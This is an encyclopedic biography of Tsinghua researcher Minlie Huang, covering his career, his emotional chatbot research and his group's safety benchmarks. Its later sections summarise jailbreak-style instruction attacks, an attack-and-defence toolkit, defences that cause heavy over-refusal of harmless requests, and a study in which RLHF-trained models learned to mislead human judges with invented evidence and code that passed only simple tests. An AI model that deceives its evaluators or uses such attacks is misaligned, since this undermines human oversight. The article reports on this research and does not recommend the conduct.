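# Minlie Huang: Tsinghua professor, leader of the CoAI group and founder of Lingxin AI

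## Education, university career and honours

Minlie Huang (黄民烈) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he leads the Conversational AI (CoAI) group. He became known for his work on dialogue systems, programs such as chatbots that converse with people in ordinary language. He first received press coverage for the Emotional Chatting Machine, a project on emotion in a chatbot's replies. In 2021 he founded a start-up, Lingxin AI. He has since turned much of his attention to large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. He studies their safety and their alignment, which means training AI systems to behave in line with what people intend and value. In 2024 he lectured on superalignment, the harder problem of aligning systems that are more capable than the people who must judge their output.

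### Doctorate and early research

Huang received his bachelor's degree in engineering physics from Tsinghua in 2000 and his doctorate in computer science there in 2006, according to *HUANG Minlie*, an undated faculty profile from the university's Xinya College. Neither the profile nor Huang's homepage on the CoAI website gives the title of his doctoral thesis or the name of his supervisor.

*A hybrid method for relation extraction from biomedical literature* (Huang, Zhu and Li, 2006) appeared in the year Huang received his doctorate. It describes a way for a program to find statements in scientific articles that two named things are connected, for instance that one protein binds to another, so that a database can store the connection. The article was published in a special issue of the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* on language processing in biomedicine. Huang's thesis was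 probably on the same problem, though one article from the same year is not enough to confirm this.

Huang's most likely supervisor is the second author, Xiaoyan Zhu. According to Tsinghua University's *Xiaoyan ZHU*, Zhu works on machine learning and dialogue systems and was vice dean of the computer science department from 2004 to 2007, while Huang was finishing his degree. Zhu also co-authored nine of the twelve papers that Huang chose for his own profile. Former students often have a list like that, but so do close colleagues, and the evidence shows only co-authorship.

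Huang worked on biomedical text for several more years. From January to July 2010 he did joint research at the National Center for Biotechnology Information, the US agency that runs the PubMed index of medical papers. In 2011 he published a paper with Aurélie Névéol and Zhiyong Lu on recommending MeSH terms, the standard subject headings that indexers assign to those papers. That year he, Zhu and Jingchen Liu also described GeneTUKit, software that matches the gene names in an article to entries in a gene database.

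By then he was also working on summarising documents and mining opinions. In 2009 he, Zhu, Chong Long and the computer scientist Ming Li published a method for summarising several documents at once, based on the theory of information distance. In that theory the distance between two texts is roughly the length of the shortest program that can turn either one into the other. This gives a mathematical measure of how much a summary loses from the original documents. Huang wrote on his Tsinghua University profile that several of his summarisation algorithms were licensed for commercial use. He also described cReviewMiner, a system that digested Chinese customers' reviews of digital products, and reported "leading results" in TREC and TAC, two evaluation contests run by the US standards agency NIST. He gave no rankings for the contests, so "leading" is his own assessment.

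Huang's work on opinion mining brought him closer to the subject he became known for. Opinion mining centres on sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable attitude. At the 2014 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in the field, he and three co-authors presented a paper on finding new words for sentiment analysis. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program has to recognise that a new slang term is a word before it can judge whether the term is praise or abuse.

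Huang's Xinya College profile, whose latest dated entries are from 2014, lists text mining, sentiment analysis and social data as his interests, but not dialogue. His grants matched these interests, covering graph-based text mining from 2009 to 2011, legal texts from 2013 to 2015, and data from social media and similar sources from 2012 to 2016. His CoAI homepage, where the honours run to 2019, lists deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), text generation and dialogue. He therefore changed fields in the second half of the 2010s, after about a decade of working on text.

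### Appointments and present title

Huang appears to have joined the faculty as soon as he graduated. *Minlie Huang*, a biography copied onto the course-listing site Coursalytics, dates his time at Tsinghua from 2006, and his homepage lists a 2008 departmental award for excellent employees. Coursalytics is a weak source, and it lists 2006 beside the title "associate professor". He probably held that title when the site copied the text rather than in 2006, since universities seldom appoint new graduates at that rank. He was also a visiting research fellow at the University of Hamburg in 2006 and a visiting professor at the National University of Singapore, for social data mining, in February 2014.

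He was probably an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and Technology by 2014, based on his Xinya College profile, and he still held that rank in 2020. DeepAI's *Minlie Huang*, an older biography on an aggregator site, lists him as an associate professor and mentions his role at the 2020 ACL conference. The Coursalytics copy gives the same rank and mentions a prize from later that year.

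Two more recent sources disagree about his present title. *Prof. Minlie Huang*, a speaker's biography for a workshop at the 2024 ACL meeting, lists him as a professor. SCAI's *Minlie HUANG* (2025), a contributor's page dated 26 April 2025 on the Singapore government's website for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as an associate professor.

The Singapore text's later date is misleading, because the organisers evidently reused a description that was at least five years old. The text lists "over 50 papers" by Huang in leading conferences and journals, whereas the DeepAI biography from about 2020 already had more than 60 and the workshop biography has more than 150. The workshop's organisers gave each academic speaker's exact rank, even though their headings used "Prof." for all of them, as English speakers loosely do. The line beneath the heading lists Huang as "Professor" and four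 of the other speakers as associate or assistant professors.

So he has been a full professor since 2024 at the latest. None of these sources gives a date for his promotion, which most likely came between late 2020 and the 2024 workshop.

The workshop biography also lists Huang as deputy director of Tsinghua's Foundation Model Center and of the Intelligent Technology and Systems Laboratory, again without starting dates. Foundation models are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The laboratory seems to be the state key laboratory where Zhu became a deputy director in 2002.

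### Honours

Huang's prizes come from his university, Chinese learned societies, conferences and companies that worked with him. The table leaves out nominations and his 2008 staff award.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Outstanding Ph.D. Thesis Award | Tsinghua University | The doctoral thesis |
| 2006 | Honored Ph.D. Graduate | Tsinghua University | His record as a doctoral student |
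| 2013 or 2014 | Beijing Higher Education Young Elite Teacher Award | Beijing's education authorities | Promise as a young university teacher |
| 2015 | Best paper | NLPCC, a Chinese conference on language processing | One paper |
| 2016 | Outstanding Collaborator Award | Samsung | Joint research with the company |
| 2017 | Winner, Short Text Conversation Challenge II | NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluation contests | A system that replies to short posts |
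| 2018 | Hanvon Youth Innovation Award | Chinese Information Processing Society | Innovation by a younger researcher |
| 2018 | Distinguished paper | IJCAI-ECAI, an international AI conference | One paper on dialogue |
| 2018 | Best demonstration | CCL, a Chinese conference on computational linguistics | A working system |
| 2019 | Collaborative Research Award | Microsoft Research Asia | Joint research with the laboratory |
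| 2019 | Wu Wenjun AI Award | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | Achievement in AI |
| 2020 | Best paper | SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research | One paper |

Huang gives two dates for the Beijing award, 2013 on his CoAI homepage and 2014 in his Xinya College profile. The award may simply have been decided in 2013 and announced in 2014.

The Hanvon and Wu Wenjun awards are the most significant of the Chinese prizes, because national societies give them to a person or project rather than to a single conference paper. The second is named after a mathematician who pioneered the proof of geometry theorems by machine. DeepAI lists the societies behind both awards but not the work that earned them. The dialogue research is the most likely reason, since both awards came a year or two after the press covered the Emotional Chatting Machine. Samsung and Microsoft Research Asia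 gave their prizes to a partner in their own projects, which shows that they valued the collaboration but not how Huang's work compares with the rest of the field.

Since 2020, Huang's recognition has come mostly through research funding and rankings. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main state funder of basic research, has supported him through a key project and its programme for distinguished young scholars, which awards some of China's most competitive grants. He has been on the AI 2000 list of influential AI scholars since 2020 and Elsevier's list of highly cited Chinese researchers since 2022. AI 2000 is produced by AMiner, an academic database that grew out of Tsinghua. Both lists are based on citations, so they add little information beyond his citation count. The young scholars grant is stronger evidence because expert reviewers compare the candidates'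 work before the foundation awards it.

### Editorial work and publication counts

Huang has been an associate editor of several journals, a role that involves choosing reviewers for submitted papers and recommending whether to accept them. His early profile lists him as an associate editor of *BMC Bioinformatics*, which matched his research at the time. By 2024 he held the same role at four other journals. *Computational Linguistics* and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* are the leading journals of his field, and the other two cover neural networks and big data.

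Conferences matter at least as much as journals in this field, and their equivalent post is area chair. An area chair oversees the reviewing of a batch of submissions, and a senior area chair (SAC) supervises several area chairs across a whole topic. Huang was an area chair for ACL in 2016 and 2020 and for EMNLP, another large language-processing conference, several times from the early 2010s. It is unclear how often he has held the senior post. His Coursalytics biography lists him as "Area Chair or SAC" more than ten times, counting both ranks together and only for ACL and EMNLP. The 2024 workshop biography lists more than ten terms as senior area chair across four conferences. He may have served that often by then, or the later wording may be a careless shortening of the earlier one.

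Huang also wrote a Chinese textbook, *Modern Natural Language Generation*. Counts of his papers vary widely depending on what they include. His own biographies count only papers in venues he regards as leading, and gave a total of more than 150 in 2024. dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, had listed 41 journal articles and 246 conference papers by 2025. CSAuthors, a database that includes unreviewed preprints, lists at least 403 papers from 2004 to late 2025. The workshop biography put his Google Scholar citations at more than 20,000 in 2024.

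These totals show that Huang runs a large and productive group whose work other researchers use, but they are a poor measure of what he did himself. CSAuthors lists four new preprints under his name for October and November 2025 alone, on topics as far apart as question answering and the compression of text into images, and nobody writes papers at that rate without many co-authors doing most of the writing. Google Scholar also counts a citation the same way whether the citing researcher drew on an idea, made routine use of a dataset or disagreed with the paper.

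In this field, the first name on a paper is normally the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually the head of the group, who may have supplied the funding and general direction. Huang is last of nine on a 2025 paper about simulating emotional support conversations, and first of five on *The superalignment of superhuman intelligence with large language models*, a journal article from the same year.

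## The CoAI group's research on conversation and emotion

Huang has worked on dialogue with students and colleagues in the CoAI group. The group's name probably came into use around 2018, though neither his homepage nor the group's code page gives a founding date. When he and four co-authors released the Emotional Chatting Machine in 2017, the Tsinghua authors listed their department and its laboratories as affiliations, not CoAI. A year later Huang shared the data for a new paper on a CoAI website, and by 2021 members listed the group first among their affiliations.

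The group seems to have grown out of Xiaoyan Zhu's team. According to Tsinghua University, that team worked on handwriting and speech recognition before 2004, then on text mining, and in recent years mainly on conversational AI. Zhu co-authored the group's two best-known papers of 2017 and 2018 but not its 2021 paper on emotional support, so Huang had probably taken over leading the research by then.

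thu-coai, the group's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, listed 86 projects in late 2024. They include CDial-GPT, a set of Chinese conversations and models trained on them; CrossWOZ, a dataset of dialogues in which the user wants to get something done; and ConvLab-2, a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems. PsyQA is a set of questions and answers on mental health, with labels for the kind of help that each answer offers. The group also built Tao Ma, a chatbot for jobs such as taking orders and running a library, and Emohaa, a mental-health support chatbot.

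### Members and co-authors

Hao Zhou was the first author of both the Emotional Chatting Machine paper and the group's 2018 paper on commonsense facts. Pei Ke earned a doctorate under Zhu and Huang and then became a postdoctoral researcher in the group, according to *Pei Ke*, a speaker page on the conference video site Underline. Ke and Huang were still publishing together in 2026, according to the ACL Anthology's *Pei Ke* page.

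Chujie Zheng, co-lead author of the emotional support paper, began a doctorate under Huang in August 2020. In October 2024 Zheng joined Alibaba's Qwen language model team, according to Zheng's homepage, *Chujie Zheng 郑楚杰*, and worked there on the QwQ reasoning models. The other lead author, Siyang Liu, and a third group member from that time, Sahand Sabour, were still writing papers with Huang in 2024.

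There is less evidence for Yuxian Gu. The Hugging Face page *Yuxian Gu* lists CoAI among Gu's organisations on the model-sharing site. MIT HAN Lab's *Yuxian Gu* describes Gu as a Tsinghua doctoral student and former lab member who worked on Jet-Nemotron, a project on efficient language models. Neither page names Gu's supervisor.

Two established researchers, Hongning Wang and Jie Tang, co-wrote many of Huang's recent papers. Wang listed CoAI as an affiliation in 2025, and Tang belongs to Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group.

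### The Emotional Chatting Machine

Chatbots of the mid-2010s commonly used a sequence-to-sequence model, which is a pair of neural networks. The first, the encoder, turns the user's message into lists of numbers. The second, the decoder, produces the reply one word at a time, calculating a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each step. Researchers had worked hard to make the replies relevant and grammatical, but nobody had given these large neural chatbots any control over emotion.

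Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Chatting Machine*, added control over the emotion of a reply. Their system, ECM, takes as input a message and an emotion for the reply: anger, disgust, happiness, liking, sadness or "other". ECM does not choose the emotion itself, because no single emotion is the correct response to a message. A sad story may draw sympathy from a friend but delight from an enemy.

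The chosen emotion affects the reply in three ways:

1. **The emotion as an input.** Each emotion has its own list of 100 numbers, which training adjusts. The decoder receives this list at every step, along with the previous word and a summary of the message.
2. **The internal memory.** A constant input pushes equally hard at every word, which can damage the grammar. ECM therefore also keeps a store of numbers for the emotion and runs it down as the reply proceeds. At each word, one gate controls how much of the store reaches the decoder, and another multiplies the store by values between 0 and 1. If those values were all 0.5, an eighth of the store would remain after three words. Training penalises whatever is left at the end, so that the reply uses up the emotion by its last word.
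3. **The external memory.** This is a vocabulary that separates emotional words, such as "lovely", from ordinary ones, such as "day". At each step ECM calculates a number α between 0 and 1, which is the share of the probability that goes to emotional words. An emotional word's final probability is α times its probability among the emotional words. An ordinary word's is (1 − α) times its probability among the ordinary words.

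One of the paper's examples is the message "Worst day ever. I arrived late because of the traffic." A plain sequence-to-sequence model replied "You were late." With sadness as the chosen emotion, ECM replied "It's depressing."

To see how the last word could be chosen, suppose the decoder has produced "It's" and α is 0.8 (all the numbers here are invented). If "depressing" has a probability of 0.5 among the emotional words, its final probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If "late" has a probability of 0.6 among the ordinary words, its final probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so "depressing" is more likely. If α were 0.1, the final probabilities would be 0.05 and 0.54, and the more likely reply would be "It's late." When the chosen emotion was happiness, ECM's actual reply was "Keep smiling! Things will get better."

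#### Training data

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to classify the emotion of a text, using 23,105 hand-labelled sentences from the Chinese blogging service Weibo. The sentences came from emotion-classification contests in 2013 and 2014. Tsinghua University's *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?*, an undated feature on Huang's work, rounds their number to 23,000 and mistakenly describes them as the conversation model's training data.

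The chatbot, ECM, learned from a much larger collection of about 218,000 posts and 4.36 million replies. There were too many replies to label by hand, so Zhou and colleagues used the classifier to label them. It was the best of the four they had tried, but it was right only 62.3% of the time, so perhaps a third of the labels ECM learned from were wrong.

The classifier identified emotions only to prepare the data and score the results, although the feature also describes ECM as a system that claimed to identify them in chat. In conversation, someone had to tell ECM which emotion to express, and Zhou and colleagues left automating that choice to future work.

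#### Human ratings

Zhou and colleagues compared ECM with a plain sequence-to-sequence model and with a simpler model of their own with only the first of the three components. Three people rated the replies to 200 posts. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether a person could plausibly have written it, and 0 or 1 on whether its emotion matched the chosen one.

| Model | Content (0–2) | Emotion (0–1) | Replies with top marks for both |
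|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 1.255 | 0.152 | 9.0% |
| Emotion as an input only | 1.256 | 0.363 | 22.8% |
| ECM | 1.299 | 0.424 | 27.2% |

ECM did best, and raters preferred its replies to those of the simpler emotional model in 56.9% of direct comparisons. Most of the improvement in emotion came from the simplest component, feeding in the emotion, which raised the score from 0.152 to 0.363. The two memories, the more original part of the design, added only another 0.061.

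The raters also found the right emotion in fewer than half of ECM's replies. Its emotion scores were about 0.70 for happiness and liking, 0.31 for sadness and only about 0.2 for anger and disgust. Its angry and disgusted replies had worse content than the plain model's, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to a lack of training data. That may be true of anger, which had the fewest examples, but it cannot fully explain the result for disgust, which had more than twice as many examples as happiness.

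ECM did much better in the paper's automatic test, expressing the chosen emotion 77.3% of the time. The human scores are the better guide, because the classifier used in the automatic test had also labelled the training data, so ECM had in effect been trained to match that classifier's labels.

Xinhua, *MIT Technology Review* and the *Guardian* were among the outlets that covered ECM, according to Huang's CoAI homepage. ECM earned the attention as the first attempt at the problem on this scale, but it usually failed to produce an angry reply when asked for one.

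### Commonsense facts in conversation

Sequence-to-sequence chatbots also often gave vague replies that would fit almost any message. In *Commonsense Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Graph Attention* (2018), Zhou, Young, Huang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of background knowledge. For instance, someone who advises asking for free water at a restaurant assumes the listener knows that restaurants have water.

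Their model takes such facts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Each fact is a triple of two concepts and the relation between them, such as (water, AtLocation, restaurant). The model uses 120,850 of these triples, which form a graph with concepts as points and relations as links.

For each word in the user's message, the model retrieves the part of the ConceptNet graph around that word. It combines those facts into one list of numbers, giving some more weight than others, and attaches the list to the word before it enters the encoder. At each step of the reply, the decoder weighs the retrieved graphs again, and then the triples within each graph. It then selects either an ordinary word or a concept from the graphs, adjusting the weight between the two at each step, as ECM did with ordinary and emotional words.

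The paper's example is the question "Why are you so breakable?" None of the models had "breakable" in its vocabulary, and the plain model produced a sentence with placeholders for some words. ConceptNet links "breakable" to "brittle", and the new model replied "Because I'm a brittle man."

The model was trained on about 3.4 million pairs of posts and replies from Reddit. Seven human judges compared its replies to 400 posts with those of three other models: a plain sequence-to-sequence model and two that used facts one at a time instead of as a graph. Leaving out ties, the judges found the new model's reply more appropriate in 60% to 62% of cases and more informative in 64% to 66%.

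This is a clear but moderate advantage, and the choice of data probably helped. Zhou, Young and colleagues had removed every Reddit exchange in which no ConceptNet fact linked the post to the reply, and they drew their test posts from what remained. The results show that the model could use a relevant fact when there was one, but not how often one is available in ordinary conversation.

The conference, IJCAI-ECAI 2018, named it one of seven distinguished papers out of 710 that it accepted.

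### Emotional support

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) criticized the group's own earlier work, arguing that a chatbot that can express sadness does little to help a user who is sad. They called emotional chatting "merely a basic quality" of a dialogue system and set the harder goal of reducing the user's distress by the end of the conversation.

Liu and colleagues adapted their method from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, which has three stages: exploration, where the helper finds out what the problem is; insight, where the helper leads the person to a deeper understanding of it; and action, where the two work out what to do. They replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's feelings is risky for a helper without experience. They also defined eight strategies for individual messages: asking questions,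 restating the problem, reflecting feelings, talking about oneself, reassuring, making suggestions, giving information, and "others".

#### The ESConv dataset

Online conversations contain few good examples of emotional support, so Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, produce them. They trained some to act as supporters, and 425 of the 5,449 applicants passed the training. Other workers came with a problem of their own, such as depression, a job crisis or a break-up, and in three quarters of the conversations the problem was current. The supporters chose a strategy before writing each message, so each message is labeled with the strategy its writer intended rather than one a later reader guessed.

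The result was ESConv, a dataset of 1,053 English conversations averaging about 30 messages each. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) gives the number of conversations as 1,300, which probably refers to a later release.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the help-seekers' negative emotion fell from an average of 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues took this as proof that the support worked, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because one of their criteria for keeping a conversation was that the help-seeker felt better afterwards, and they had no comparison group of people who had simply chatted.

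#### Tests with chatbots

Liu and colleagues then trained a small version of BlenderBot, an existing open-domain chatbot, on the dataset. Their main model first predicts a strategy and then writes a reply to fit it. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each talked to two models and compared them, with 100 conversations for each pair of models.

| Main model against | Preferred main model | Preferred the other |
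|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot without ESConv training | 73 | 20 |
| BlenderBot trained on ESConv without strategies | 51 | 34 |
| The same design with random strategies | 56 | 36 |

The conversations made the biggest difference. Adding the strategies helped less, and the 51 to 34 result missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although the model's lead on comforting passed it. Choosing the right strategy at the right time mattered, since random strategies did clearly worse. All of these figures are users' preferences straight after one chat, and they don't measure whether anybody felt better the next day.

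### What large language models changed

All three systems are now obsolete. ECM was a small network that took a week to train on a single graphics card and answered one message at a time. Large language models learn emotional language and everyday facts from the same huge body of text. A user can ask for a sad reply, or one that takes account of how restaurants work, and the model can produce it without special memories for emotion or separate graphs of facts.

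ESConv has stayed useful longer than the models, because researchers still need real conversations for comparison. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support systems, counted 330 citations of it by June 2025. Much of the newer data comes from language models: one collection, ServeForEmo, has 3,700 conversations in which models played the help-seeker, the counsellor and the supporter. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of how synthetic counselling differs from human counselling, uses ESConv as its public sample of real support and adopts its eight strategies. The study also notes the dataset's limits. The supporters were trained crowdworkers rather than professionals, the conversations are fairly short, and supporters often talk about themselves, which professional counsellors avoid.

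Huang's group moved from building emotional abilities into chatbots to measuring those that language models already had. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of emotional intelligence. *SocialEval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle social situations, using hand-written stories in Chinese and English that branch according to what the character does. The models did worse than people at both reaching their goals and using interpersonal skills. They also preferred kind behaviour even when it made them fail. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since.

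### Recent work on general language models

Much of the group's recent work is not specifically about conversation. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ExPO, a method that shortens the training used to fit a model to human preferences. This training changes the model's parameters, its internal numbers, only slightly. ExPO compares the parameters before and after a short period of training, then moves them further in the same direction without more training. In one experiment, a model that had completed 20% of the training steps before ExPO was applied outperformed one that had completed them all.

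ExPO also raised the scores of existing open models with 1.8 billion to 70 billion parameters on two common tests of chatbot quality. Both tests use another language model to judge the answers, and people may not always agree with its ratings.

*Glyph* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of tokens needed to process long documents. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. Glyph turns the text into images of pages and gives them to a model that can read images. One image token can cover several text tokens. *Jane Eyre* comes to about 240,000 text tokens, too many for a model with a limit of 128,000, but only about 80,000 image tokens.

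Small type saves tokens but is harder to read, so Cheng and colleagues searched automatically over fonts, sizes, spacing and resolution, using a language model to suggest changes to the best settings so far. They then trained the image-reading model further on pages in the best layout found.

Glyph averaged 50.6% on LongBench, a set of tasks on long texts, while using about a third of the tokens. Qwen3-8B, a text model of similar size, scored 47.5%, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1 scored 56.0%. With long inputs, Glyph processed the text up to 4.8 times faster and produced the answer up to 4.4 times faster than the text model it was compared with.

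Glyph's results were weaker on Ruler, a test that mostly involves finding specific details in a long text. With four-fold compression it scored 72.2%, while four text models of similar size scored between 86% and 89%. It overtook them, at 91.2%, only when sharper images cut the compression to 2.2-fold. Cheng and colleagues had also left out the task of copying long random codes, because image-reading models often mix up the characters. The method thus suits questions about the content of a novel or report better than work that requires reading every character correctly.

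Glyph was a joint project with Zhipu AI, the Beijing company that develops the GLM language models. Eleven of its fourteen authors list Zhipu as an affiliation and three list CoAI, including Huang, the corresponding author. The group has also continued its work on evaluation. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write, and its authors include Huang, Hongning Wang and Jie Tang.

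## Safety tests of language models and the superalignment proposal

The group's safety work began with its chatbots. A chatbot that talks freely with strangers will sometimes insult them, agree with their prejudices or encourage them to hurt themselves. By 2022 the group had listed the ways a reply can be unsafe, and Huang had co-written COLD, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) for detecting offensive language in Chinese. After ChatGPT appeared, the group extended the list to large language models.

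### The 2023 assessment of Chinese models

*Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts unsafe replies into eight scenarios: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive topics (mainly politics), physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. It adds six kinds of "instruction attack", which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. For instance, an attacker might tell the model to ignore the original question or to play a character with violent views.

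Crowdworkers wrote 8,881 test prompts and earned double pay for those that drew an unsafe reply. The group published about a quarter of the prompts and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT to judge whether each reply was safe, choosing it over ChatGPT because ChatGPT sometimes refused the task. A model's total score was its percentage of safe replies, averaged over the 14 categories.

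ChatGPT came first with 98.4. Two versions of ChatGLM, from Jie Tang's group and Zhipu, scored about 97. The group also ranked its own model against these competitors: MiniChat, which CoAI built with Lingxin AI, scored 92.2. OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 43.0.

Sun and colleagues also reported that every model did worse on instruction attacks than on the ordinary scenarios, but the leaderboard in their paper shows this only for the top six of its 12 models. The bottom six did better on the attacks, perhaps because models that are poor at following instructions are also poor at following malicious ones.

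A larger flaw is that the scoring counts a refusal as a safe reply. A model that refused every request would score 100, so the test cannot distinguish a careful model from a useless one.

### SafetyBench

Using a language model as judge was another weakness, because its mistakes affect the scores. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using 11,435 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. It kept seven of the eight scenarios, dropping sensitive topics because the accepted answer to a political question may differ between Chinese and English.

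About 2,000 questions came from exams, many of them from Chinese middle schools. ChatGPT generated about 3,500 more, which people checked, and the rest came from existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues used Baidu's translation service to put every question into both languages, because ChatGPT had sometimes refused to translate or had turned an unsafe option into a safe one.

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. GPT-4 scored highest, with 89.2% in Chinese and 88.9% in English, about ten points ahead of GPT-3.5. Random guessing would score 36.7%. GPT-4 did worst on unfairness and bias, partly because it misclassified factual descriptions of discrimination as prejudice. The quality checks probably raised its scores a little, because the team rechecked only the questions where GPT-4's answer differed from the human answer, so any errors common to both remained.

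Choosing a safe answer from a list is also different from giving one. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 70 difficult questions as ordinary requests and put them to six models. The models that chose well also tended to reply safely (correlation 0.91). But Baichuan-chat-13B, which answered only 22.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, replied safely to 75.7% of the open-ended requests. SafetyBench can therefore rank models roughly, but its scores are a poor guide to how often a model behaves unsafely.

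*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tests whether a model refuses when every option that would complete the task is unsafe. SafetyBench cannot detect a model that picks the least bad option when it should pick none, because its questions always include a right answer.

### Agent-SafetyBench

By 2024 developers were turning language models into agents, which use tools to send emails, change files or control equipment. An agent can do harm without writing anything offensive. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-SafetyBench*, built 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments, with 250 cases for each of eight risks:

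- leaking sensitive data
- losing money or other property
- spreading unsafe or false information
- causing physical harm
- breaking the law or ethical standards
- disrupting a working system
- contributing to harmful code
- writing unsafe text without using any tool

In one case, the user asks for the current infection rate of a disease. One tool returns an incorrect figure of 50%, and a second tool could check the source. An agent that passes on the figure without checking it fails. This is one of ten "failure modes" that the benchmark records. Others include inventing missing details and using a tool that carries a warning.

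GPT-4o correctly judged only 75.5% of a sample of 200 records, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 4,000 records they had labelled by hand. The small model correctly judged 91.5% of the same kind of sample.

None of the 16 agents reached 60%. Claude 3 Opus scored 59.8%, GPT-4o 44.2% and the weakest, Qwen2.5-7B, 18.8%. The average was 68.4% on cases without tools and 30.4% on cases with them. It was 15.6% on cases that involved spreading unsafe information. A prompt that described the ten failure modes with examples helped the stronger agents somewhat, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 70%.

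Zhang and colleagues also dealt with the flaw in the 2023 scoring by measuring helpfulness separately. On tasks that an agent could complete safely, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as helpful as the much less safe Qwen2.5-7B, so its safety score did not come from refusing everything.

The 60% threshold means little because two agents missed it by less than a percentage point and the scorer was wrong about one time in twelve. The scorer was trained on records from only two of the 16 agents tested and may be less reliable on the others. The test cases were built to provoke mistakes, so the scores do not measure how often accidents happen in normal use. Some of the environments, such as one for "mind cloning", have no real counterpart yet.

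The scores are also for models from 2024. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still cites the 60% result and lists the benchmark as the largest of its kind by number of cases. Newer tests are closer to real conditions. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 356 tasks with real tools in a sealed-off computer environment. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs 580 scenarios on platforms that companies use to build agents. Neither can directly update the 2024 scores, because the tasks are different.

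### The AISafetyLab toolkit

Researchers had meanwhile published many ways to attack and defend language models, usually testing them on different models and prompts. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 attacks, 16 defences and seven scoring methods in one free software package. It works with whatever prompts the user loads and has no risk categories of its own.

Their first experiment used 50 harmful instructions and Vicuna-7B, a model they chose because its safety was weak. Meta's Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. A separate test counted how often each defence made the model refuse harmless requests. These are some of the results, with attack success averaged over the 13 attacks:

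| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Goal Prioritization (CoAI) | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| Robust Aligned | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Safe Unlearning (CoAI) | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Erase and Check | 23.1% | 99.6% |

Some defences work mainly by making the model useless. Prompt Guard, which screens requests before they reach the model, looks perfect in this test, but the test covers only 13 known attacks on one weak model.

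The scoring was also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues themselves noted that one attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, often counted as a success when the model only told a harmless story or repeated the question. The toolkit makes comparisons easier, but its results are only as accurate as the scorer the user picks.

### When human judges are misled

Developers usually align a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. This works only as far as the raters can recognise a good answer.

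*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people can't reliably judge a model's output. Huang was one of nine authors, from Tsinghua, Anthropic and three American universities. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. They saw output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The story questions were tested with two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on general chatbot preferences.

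| Task | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved more answers after training, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed harder ones.

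Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll disputed that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the ICLR conference's blog site. They examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. When they supplied the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

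Wen's team defended the set-up in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that cutting long texts is common in RLHF, and that real raters don't have time to read a long source either.

That is a fair description of some raters, but it does not support the claim about ordinary training, since no careful developer would train a model on questions it cannot answer. The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Fluri and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They reran only one of the three experiments, and did so without human judges. The original study therefore shows that a model can learn to fool people who are short of time, but it probably exaggerates how readily normal training produces this.

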